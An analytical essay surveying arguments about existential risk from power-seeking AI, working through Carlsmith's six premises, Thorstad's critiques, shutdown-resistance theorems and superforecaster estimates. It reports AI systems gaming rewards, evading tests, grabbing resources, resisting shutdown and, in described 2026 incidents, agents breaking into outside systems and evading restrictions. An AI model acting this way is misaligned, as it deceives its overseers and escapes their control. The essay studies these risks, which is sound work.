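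One attempt to fill the gap is based on how many possible goals would give a very capable system reasons to push people aside. Most would, because power and resources help with almost any goal. The proposed conclusion is that such a system will probably push people aside.

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the share of possible designs with some feature is a poor guide to whether a real machine will have it, because engineers do not choose designs at random. Most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one arrangement has all of them shut, yet nobody expects to board a plane with an open window. Predicting what goals AI systems will have therefore requires looking at how developers make them.

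Garfinkel thought work on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, and he wanted the field to grow. But he was uncomfortable that so many people had changed careers because of arguments that hardly anyone had checked.

His own account of how developers make AI systems starts with a cleaning robot. Suppose its makers reward it in simulation only for removing dust. It may throw out dusty valuables or rip open the sofa to get at the dust inside. Its makers will notice, and nobody will buy it. To make a robot they can sell, they have to find better ways of conveying what they want, perhaps by having people rate its behaviour or by letting it watch a human cleaner. In such cases, giving a system good goals is part of making it useful. The classic argument tends to treat the two as separate tasks, as if developers would first build an extremely intelligent system and then have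 to choose a goal for it before a deadline.

He had a similar doubt about stories in which a system obeys an instruction too literally. He thought a system that learned from human ratings, or from examples of people carrying out requests, would learn the ordinary meaning of "make more paperclips". Chatbots trained on human feedback usually understand what people mean, which mostly supports his view.

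A system that understands what people want will not necessarily act on it, though, and Garfinkel acknowledged several ways his reassurance could fail. Some jobs are harder to judge than cleaning. If an AI system plans cities, alignment techniques might be good enough to make its plans look sensible but not to make them safe, and the harm could take years to appear. Someone who wants to cause destruction might keep working on a system that any normal developer would abandon. A system might also learn a goal that matches its makers' wishes in training but not in new surroundings. It would then pursue the wrong goal competently, which is worse than breaking down.

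The Anthropic and OpenAI experiments described earlier, on harmful goals and hidden intentions, are small examples of what worried him. They are a reason not to assume that developers will notice bad goals and remove them. But the Anthropic researchers planted the harmful goals themselves, so their experiment is better evidence of how hard such goals are to remove than of how often they arise. We can't learn that frequency by counting possible goals either.

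### The arguments that do without a sudden jump

The faster AI improves, the less chance developers have to notice problems. Garfinkel thought many of the classic arguments assumed what he called a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI systems stay narrow and fairly unimportant until, within a day or a month, somebody has one that can do everything a human can. He found it at least as plausible that AI systems would take over more and more tasks over many years, with some becoming superhuman at particular jobs long before any could do every job.

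Adamczewski (2019) pointed out in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that the assumption supports three of the claims in Bostrom's book that make catastrophe look likely.

| Claim | How a sudden jump supports it | What changes if progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system could overpower everybody else | No other system comes close to it in ability | Rivals of similar strength may resist it |
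| Developers cannot solve alignment by trial and error | The first serious failure may be the last | Weaker systems fail first and do less damage |
| A system could behave well until it is strong enough to rebel (a "treacherous turn") | No weaker system has tried it and given the game away | Clumsier systems attempt deception and people catch them |

By the time of Adamczewski's essay, several writers had stopped relying on a jump. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, argued that even gradual progress could end with AI systems' values shaping the future instead of human ones. Bostrom's version requires one AI system to be far ahead of all the others, while theirs only requires AI systems in general to be far ahead of people, which could happen with thousands of competing systems and no single moment of takeover.

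These later arguments need less unusual assumptions, but they provide fewer reasons to expect disaster. If misalignment shows up early, when systems are weak, people may be able to fix it. One commenter on Adamczewski's essay replied that people may see a fault without being able to repair it, and that companies may keep using a system that is "aligned enough" to be profitable. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban the research and others speed it up in the hope of finding a solution. Garfinkel's example of climate change suggests that both sides have a point. People have had decades of warning and have not dealt with the problem, but they are better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

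Other writers had dropped misalignment as well and worried instead that AI would help malicious people, make war between great powers more likely, or erode human values through competition. Adamczewski thought these harms would rarely be existential in scale. Anyone persuaded mainly by these worries would need a reason other than Bostrom's for ranking AI above other dangers.

A person can also take the sudden jump seriously without expecting it. One commenter suspected that many people moved by the classic argument thought a jump less than 50 per cent likely, perhaps much less, but still worth preparing for. That position is sensible, but any estimate of the total risk must then take the low probability into account. If a jump has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe half the time, it adds 5 percentage points to the total risk, not 50.

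### Would self-improvement keep accelerating?

The main reason to expect a jump is that AI systems might do AI research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one still, and so on. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the most careful case against expecting this process to go very far. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is many times more intelligent than people. He grants that AI may reach roughly human level, but disputes that this kind of growth would follow.

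The hypothesis requires intelligence to grow extremely fast. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, this would take 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months, and approaches infinity at month 18.

Bostrom explains such growth with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

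Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that the effort grows in proportion to their intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays the same, and faster than exponentially if it falls. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the added difficulty cancels out the added effort and intelligence grows linearly. Good explained why the effort would increase, but the outcome depends just as much on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

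Thorstad expects improvements in AI to get much harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. They kept up the pace only because companies spent enormously more on research. He adds that chips eventually run into limits set by heat, money and the size of atoms.

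The history of chips also supports the case for superintelligence, because companies sustained progress for more than forty years by adding researchers, even as ideas became harder to find. If AI systems could do the research, companies could add researchers by copying software and paying for computers to run it. Thorstad answers that the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it. That is right, but Bostrom's formula divides effort by difficulty, so enough extra effort can outpace rising difficulty for a while. Physical limits mean that growth must stop eventually, but it could still continue until AI is beyond human control.

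David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends the hypothesis, has to show more than a temporary burst. He proposes that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer despite being only somewhat more capable than an average person, who designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer.

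Thorstad also cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in, for example, the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. This argument is weaker than it looks because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the unit, and intelligence has no agreed unit. This also makes it hard to know what people mean when they predict a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a human. Thorstad makes this point himself, noting that transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years but that few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

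His point about bottlenecks matters most for judging what happens as AI systems take over parts of AI research. The slowest steps limit the speed of the whole process. If AI instantly did the work that now takes up nine-tenths of research time, and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up only tenfold. If it instantly did the work that takes up a quarter of the time, research would speed up by only a third. A company could therefore hand over a large share of its research to AI without anything like an explosion, and figures for how much code or analysis AI produces do not measure acceleration. A lasting increase in the speed of progress, after allowing for any extra money and computing power, would be better evidence. For a runaway process, that increase would also have to grow with each new generation of systems.

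Thorstad shows that the singularity hypothesis needs much more support than Chalmers or Bostrom gave it. But the argument for AI risk can be made without it. Human-level systems that improved a thousandfold over twenty years would fall short of Bostrom's forecast and still leave people very little time to adjust.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest current version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Unlike the orthogonality thesis alone, their argument gives a reason to expect bad goals. Developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. They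 conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly want something other than what its makers intended, and that humanity would not survive if it got what it wanted.

This answers Garfinkel's complaint about counting possible designs, because it concerns the process that developers use. That also makes the book harder to dismiss than the paperclip story. But the comparison with evolution is limited, because AI developers can to some extent inspect their results, foresee problems and change course on purpose, which evolution could not do. The experiments on hidden intentions show that developers' corrections sometimes fail, but not that they nearly always will.

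The claim that people would lose to a superintelligence is easier to support. *The Problem*, an online essay, argues that the gap between people and smarter-than-human AI would be large. It points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire. AI systems already write prose and computer code far faster than people do. The essay concludes that a system able to do everything the cleverest people can do would keep that speed advantage. Switching speed is a poor measure of how fast a mind thinks, since a slow brain can do many things at once, but even a tenfold lead in thinking speed would matter in a conflict.

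The argument's weak point is its near-certainty. The conclusion that "everyone dies" follows only if misaligned goals are almost inevitable and people have no real chance of finding and fixing them in weaker systems first. If AI improves gradually, people will have many chances to do this, though they may waste them. Someone who finds each step fairly likely has good reason to fear superintelligence and to want developers to slow down, but not to share the certainty in the book's title.

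## Carlsmith's six premises on power-seeking AI

Even if each step towards disaster is fairly likely, none is certain, so we still have to work out how likely the whole sequence is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) does this by splitting the argument into six premises and giving his credence in each, meaning the probability he assigns to it. Joe Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, one of which is about power-seeking.

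Like the later arguments that Adamczewski described, Carlsmith's doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He set a deadline of 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live long enough to see whether he was right. His report is about how dangerous AI is. It leaves aside what people could do to lower the risk and how that work compares with work on other problems, so it doesn't address whether AI risk should come first.

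### The premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. Advanced systems outperform the best people at something that brings real power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Planning systems make and carry out plans using a model of the world. In strategically aware systems, that model is good enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people. The Go program AlphaGo makes plans but has no strategic awareness.

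| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
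| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The 40 per cent for premise 5, for example, is Carlsmith's credence in that premise if power-seeking systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Because the credences are conditional, one can multiply them without assuming that the premises are independent. Multiplying the first five gives a probability of only 5.4 per cent that all five are true.

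The product of the premises' probabilities is a minimum, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some premises were false. For example, somebody might accidentally release a dangerous system that never looked worth deploying. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also warns that splitting an argument into many steps can make the product artificially low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability.

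In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises. Even if the first two premises were certain, the product of all six would be only 9.9 per cent, so faster progress in AI cannot fully account for the increase unless it also makes the later premises more likely.

Carlsmith published a shorter version of the report in 2025 as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. It keeps the 2070 deadline, the estimate of more than 10 per cent, and the six premises in slightly shorter wording. But Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, had already announced the chapter as an edited version less than half as long. The chapter is therefore older than its publication date suggests, and isn't a fresh assessment of the AI systems of 2025.

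In the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported that he had estimated the premises' probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3 per cent overall. He later thought his estimate for premise 4 was too low and raised the overall figure to about 4 per cent. He was a little more hopeful than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but considered their difference tiny compared with the uncertainty in both their estimates.

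### His reasons

Carlsmith based his 65 per cent estimate for premise 1 on published forecasts and his own judgement. In Ajeya Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy, the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 was more than 65 per cent. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 54 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Surveys of experts were less helpful because the answers depended heavily on the question asked. In 2017 the median expert gave at least a 30 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but at most a 10 per cent chance that labour would be fully automated by then.

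Carlsmith's main reason for premise 2 is that planning is useful. Running a company, a political campaign or a series of experiments means choosing actions for their likely results, and a system that can't do that can't take over much of the work. The cheapest training methods might also produce planners whether or not anyone wants them, and he counts that as an incentive too. If flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, people have an incentive to build flammable tables, even if they would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

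Carlsmith allows a 20 per cent chance that premise 2 is false because a collection of narrow systems might do the same jobs. One could propose business plans, another could predict their profits, and a third could check that they were legal. Even then, the collection as a whole might plan and have strategic awareness. He is also wary of his own intuitions here, because people have often wrongly assumed that a machine would need some human ability to do a human task.

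Premise 3 is about alignment. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as with Garfinkel's cleaning robot. A real AI system that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the measure of success is perfect. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, the system may learn to look for green arrows, and its developers won't find out until it enters a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

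Testing also becomes less reliable if a system can recognise a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test and start again afterwards. They did this without understanding it, but a more sophisticated system might do it knowingly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use.

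Because of these difficulties, Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power improperly in any situation. But a safe system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers have more ways to achieve that. They can give it short-term goals or narrow skills, or limit what it can access. Ordinary tests should expose many faults, and companies have good reasons not to sell a system that might turn on them. He therefore gives premise 3 a probability of only 40 per cent.

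If premise 3 is true, developers can easily build useful systems that look safe but aren't. Carlsmith compares such systems to chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than people. At first the chimps stay in a laboratory and design vaccines in return for food. Then a pandemic starts, or a rival country gains an advantage, and people give the chimps more and more influence because they would lose too much by refusing. Less cautious users put pressure on everybody else. But he also expects smaller failures to give some warning, and nearly everyone would want to avoid a mistake that did a trillion dollars of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina). He gives premise 4 a probability of 65 per cent.

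Damage on the scale of six hurricanes is far less than a permanent loss of human control. To take control permanently, AI systems might need money, computers, factories and people willing to work for them, while governments, companies and better-behaved AI systems tried to stop them. Disasters also provoke reactions. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too much. But a reaction can treat the symptom without fixing the cause, as when punishing an AI system for lying only teaches it to lie more carefully. Carlsmith gives premise 5 a probability of 40 per cent.

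He gives premise 6 95 per cent and says he hasn't thought about it very much.

### Power as a means to other goals

Premises 3 and 4 both depend on a link between having the wrong goal and seeking power. This link is known as instrumental convergence, and the paperclip story also depends on it. Agents with very different final goals would all find survival, money, computing power and freedom from interference useful. In his version, Carlsmith expects that an APS system that sometimes plans in pursuit of bad objectives would, by default, also seek power improperly in at least some situations.

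Misalignment might do only limited damage if it didn't lead AI systems to seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies town A but not town B, against its designers' wishes. People could be badly hurt, but the operators can switch the system off and repair it if it doesn't resist. The system becomes much more dangerous if its plan for supplying town A better includes taking over more computers and locking the operators out.

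Simple AI systems have already learned to take control of useful objects. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, the seekers learned to climb in using a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. OpenAI didn't try to discourage this behaviour, so we can't tell from the experiment how hard it would be to train away.

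Critics often object that most people aren't especially power-hungry, even though they have goals and can plan. Carlsmith replies that this is partly because power is usually hard to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system that could gain power easily would be more like the person crossing the street. Others object that people want power because evolution favoured ancestors who sought it, and that AI systems have a different history. Carlsmith's argument doesn't rely on that history, since power is useful to anyone with a goal.

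Carlsmith is less confident about what training will do. It might produce systems that never consider seizing power, even when they have bad goals that seizing power would advance. He thinks this would be hard to achieve, because the system would have to keep overlooking an option it was clever enough to see. Still, he names instrumental convergence as one of the parts of his argument most likely to mislead.

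### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests this part of the argument more closely than anybody else on the sceptical side. He thinks that people who write about instrumental convergence run together three claims:

1. Power would help an agent to achieve most of the goals it might have.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
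3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently and catastrophically.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the second doesn't follow from it, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad says he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The third claim doesn't follow from the second either. Nearly everyone pursues some money and influence, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. According to Thorstad, the argument for AI catastrophe depends on the third claim, while its defenders mostly argue for the first.

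He is right that the first claim isn't enough, but his third claim is stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires. Premise 4 is only that *some* deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, which could be true even if most intelligent agents would never do so. Most people don't try to conquer their neighbours, but a few have, and they did enormous harm. An AI system could also copy itself, so a single bad design might produce many bad agents.

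Premise 5 also concerns the combined effect of power-seeking by many AI systems. Each could take a modest amount of power, and together they could leave people with very little, even if none of them aimed at that result. Carlsmith points out that no single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how people run it. Answering Thorstad's question about how far each agent would go therefore doesn't settle how much power people would keep.

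Thorstad also asks whether anyone has shown that catastrophic power-seeking is likely, but on Carlsmith's original numbers it isn't. If people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, the chance that power-seeking ends in disempowerment is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4, or about 10 per cent. That estimate might still be reasonable even if Thorstad is entirely right that nobody has established his third claim. His criticism is a bigger problem for people who think catastrophe is the default, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. But it also means Carlsmith needs a better reason than instrumental convergence for choosing 10 per cent over 1 per cent.

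### How bad would the misalignment have to be?

One possible reason is that developers will misalign their systems. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that gives slightly too much weight to whether people drink green tea is misaligned, since nobody intended that goal, but it won't overthrow anyone to achieve it.

Carlsmith describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough. An agent might care far too little about people losing control, or it might care a good deal but value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the loss. For example, a system that counted human disempowerment as a loss of a million points and each extra paperclip as a gain of one would accept disempowerment in exchange for two million paperclips.

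People often illustrate how badly goals can go wrong with a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. There are also real but much smaller examples. One simulated agent, which lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see, put a bucket over its head, which blocked its view. Another, trained to open chests with keys, ignored the chests and collected keys when keys were plentiful.

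Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced AI from these examples, because they involve very simple systems or instructions that leave out nearly everything people care about. Language models are trained on text about almost every area of human life and usually understand what a request leaves unsaid. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He got a similar refusal when he suggested collecting keys and leaving the chests shut.

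GPT-4o's answers are good evidence that language models won't misread instructions in the way Russell's story requires. But Carlsmith, like Garfinkel, accepts that a system could understand what people want without pursuing it. A power-seeking system that understood the question would give the same answer as one that cared about cancer patients. GPT-4o probably wasn't hiding a plan, so its refusal is mildly reassuring about that model. The same refusal from a much more capable system would be less reassuring, because that system would be better at working out what the questioner hoped to hear.

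The model was also answering a hypothetical question. It had no way to induce tumours and nothing to gain from a cure. People often describe their behaviour as better than it is, and we learn more by watching them when they could take a shortcut. Thorstad might answer that the burden of proof lies with those who predict catastrophe, and that none of their examples comes near the degree of misalignment their argument requires. That was a fair description of the tomato and key examples, but whether it is still fair depends on how AI agents behave when they can act.

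### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, because most later theorems build on it. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's power in a state *s* is, roughly, how well it could expect to do from there onwards, averaged over the goals it might have:

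power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward obtainable from *s* − reward in *s* itself)

Subtracting the reward in *s* leaves only future rewards, which the agent can still influence. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues then ask what happens when the same rewards are assigned to different states. In a simplified case, an agent will spend the rest of time in one of four states. One is "switched off", and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and "switched off" gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, an agent that wants as much reward as possible will avoid being switched off. If staying on gave access to 99 states instead of three, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

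Their theorems generalise this. If one state offers all the options of another under different names, and perhaps more, it gives the agent at least as much power under most arrangements of the rewards. Moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be the best choice, as long as each move leads somewhere the agent can't otherwise reach. "Most" here means that at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents will tend to resist shutdown, and conjecture that they will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

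Thorstad first objects that resisting shutdown is the wrong thing to prove, because it explains why people couldn't just turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the agent would try. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that only wanted to save whales would seek it too. An agent that wants to keep its options open may also have a reason to leave people in charge of their own affairs. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, notes that disempowering them could reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to deal with.

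In his next objection, engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of harmless states where the agent can wander about counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there tends to be the best choice, so developers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. Nobody believes this, because a clever agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike. The number of states an option leads to therefore isn't a good guide to what the agent will choose, including when one of the options is shutdown.

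Finally, Thorstad doubts that we can learn how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. He uses himself as an example. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. If the values he puts on those two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more arrangements in which he commits crimes. But these possibilities don't make him any more likely to commit one. This is Garfinkel's objection to counting possible designs, applied to an agent's values.

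These objections succeed against using the theorems to predict disaster. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier working paper by Thorstad (2024), listed five challenges to such theorems. He expects many of his points to apply to later results, but at least one of those, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns trained agents specifically, so it may be less open to the complaint that Turner's model leaves out training. The original theorems still usefully show that a machine needs no survival instinct or love of power to resist being switched off, and Thorstad's criticism does not undermine this. Carlsmith mentions the theorems but does not rest his case on them, so it depends mostly on whether real training produces bad enough goals.

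### Would losing power be a catastrophe?

The last two premises both use the word "disempowerment", and Adam Bales, one of the three philosophers behind the survey, distinguishes three senses of it in a separate paper. According to Thorstad, Bales argues that many of these could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. People might, for example, lose their say over how the economy develops but keep their homes, their freedom and their safety. Most people already have little influence over the world economy, and few would call their lives a catastrophe.

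A weaker sense of disempowerment makes premise 5 more likely to be true and premise 6 less likely. Carlsmith's probabilities for the two multiply to 38 per cent. Somebody using a weaker sense might give 70 per cent to premise 5 and 50 per cent to premise 6, for a similar product of 35 per cent. It would be a mistake to combine the 70 per cent for premise 5, which uses the weak sense, with Carlsmith's 95 per cent for premise 6, which uses the strong one. The result would be 67 per cent, reached by the same kind of equivocation that Müller and Cannon thought they had found in the classic argument.

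Carlsmith partly guards against this by specifying that the disempowerment is permanent and unintended and affects nearly everyone. He allows that sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, especially if the systems are conscious, but he wants people to choose it with some understanding of what they are doing.

Other critics accept that people could lose everything but deny that this would make the future worse. Thorstad mentions several versions of this view. Some philosophers hold that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, so a future without them is no loss. Others think our descendants might suffer, or that whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. One could also hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover the right values, but Carlsmith doubts this for much the same reasons as Häggström.

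Someone who gives no weight to future people can reject premise 6 as Carlsmith means it and still have strong reasons to prevent a takeover that would kill everyone alive. But on that view, Bostrom's figures no longer support ranking AI risk above malaria and pandemics, and a peaceful loss of control that left everyone comfortable might rank below both.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Carlsmith wrote before companies were selling AI agents that could work on their own for hours. METR, a research organisation, measures the longest tasks that such agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reported that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, are nearer four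 months. By May METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

This makes Carlsmith's 65 per cent for premise 1 look low. If a 16-hour limit kept doubling every four months, it would reach a full working year in a little over two years. The trend may not last, and completing half of a set of mostly software tasks is a long way from running an army or a laboratory, but Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, which is 44 years away. Premise 2 also looks stronger. Carlsmith's main doubt was that useful AI might not involve much planning, but companies are now competing to sell agents that plan.

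Even if both premises were certain, Carlsmith's original estimate would rise only to the 9.9 per cent mentioned above. Growth in AI ability could raise it further only indirectly, by leaving developers much less time to work on alignment if they reach powerful systems in 2030 rather than 2060.

Evidence about the next premises comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had got into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. METR investigated the OpenAI case and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents had no reason to value access to those systems for its own sake, but they took it because it was useful for something else, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

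The incidents bear most directly on premise 3. Two well-funded companies with strong reasons to control their agents failed to keep them within bounds. But the agents were being tested on hacking, so breaking into systems was part of the task. The Anthropic tests were also misconfigured. An agent that wrongly believes a target is part of the exercise has made a factual mistake, and Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the agent's objectives. The disclosures are stronger evidence about the companies' ability to contain agents than about how the agents would behave in ordinary use.

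Suppose such incidents were twice as likely if premise 3 is true as if it is false. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for premise 3 would rise to 57 per cent, and the total, with the first two premises certain, would rise to about 14 per cent. If the incidents were only 1.2 times as likely, premise 3 would rise to 44 per cent and the total to 11 per cent.

The incidents also weaken what Thorstad can infer from GPT-4o's refusals. If asked whether it was acceptable to break into a stranger's computers to do better on a test, the later agents would probably have said no, but agents did it anyway. The earlier OpenAI experiment on hidden intentions also suggests that what a system says can be a poor guide to what it does. But breaking into a company to learn about a test is very far from trying to take control away from humanity. The agents' behaviour fits Thorstad's second claim, that agents will pursue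 power, but gives little support to his third, so his distinction between the two is useful here.

Premise 4 is about deployed systems and a trillion dollars of damage, and the incidents involved neither. The response to them is more relevant, because Carlsmith's main reason for doubting premise 4 was that early warnings might work. The warnings led both companies to pause some of their training or testing, but the first round of fixes wasn't enough. In September, after OpenAI's first pause, another of its agents got around its restrictions during a training run.

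None of this settles premise 5, which is about whether such failures grow until nobody can stop them. One would expect small, contained failures early on whether or not later ones become uncontrollable. If they are equally likely in both cases, seeing one shouldn't change the 40 per cent estimate. It is also hard to infer much from people having stopped these agents, because undetected break-ins go unreported.

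We would learn more if agents kept access they no longer needed after finishing a task, or if engineers found the agents but couldn't remove them. Fewer recorded incidents would be encouraging only if researchers could check that the agents had stopped trying, since the number would also fall if agents had become better at hiding.

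## What superforecasters and modellers made of the six premises

Carlsmith's percentages are one person's judgements, and someone could accept the structure of his argument but give very different numbers. In 2022 and 2023, a group of superforecasters, people picked for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, worked through the six premises one at a time. Around the same time, a health economist and a team of modellers experimented with the arithmetic that turns the premises into a single figure.

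### The Good Judgment exercise

In September 2022, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, collected reviews of Carlsmith's report from 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Like Carlsmith, they gave a probability for each premise assuming the earlier ones were true. They also gave a separate probability for the argument as a whole. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the results.

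The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project. After FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for it. The results went against Carlsmith, so the funding is not an obvious source of bias.

The questions closely followed a survey that earlier reviewers of the report had completed. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* warned those reviewers that some of the claims were imprecise and asked only for rough probabilities. Superforecasters usually earn their reputations on questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, so this kind of question was unfamiliar to them. One gave two answers to every question because the answer depended on what "strategic awareness" meant, and Carlsmith averaged the two.

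The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add their views. Everyone had a last chance to update in May 2023, and Good Judgment took the median of the final forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters' final median, 2023 |
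|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until it disempowers nearly everyone for good | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
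| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six figures above, multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| The forecasters' own overall figure | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

### Where they disagree with Carlsmith

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology. The first three premises are that people will be able to build powerful planning systems, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to build than dangerous ones. The superforecasters' final figures for these premises multiply to 42 per cent, twice Carlsmith's 21 per cent.

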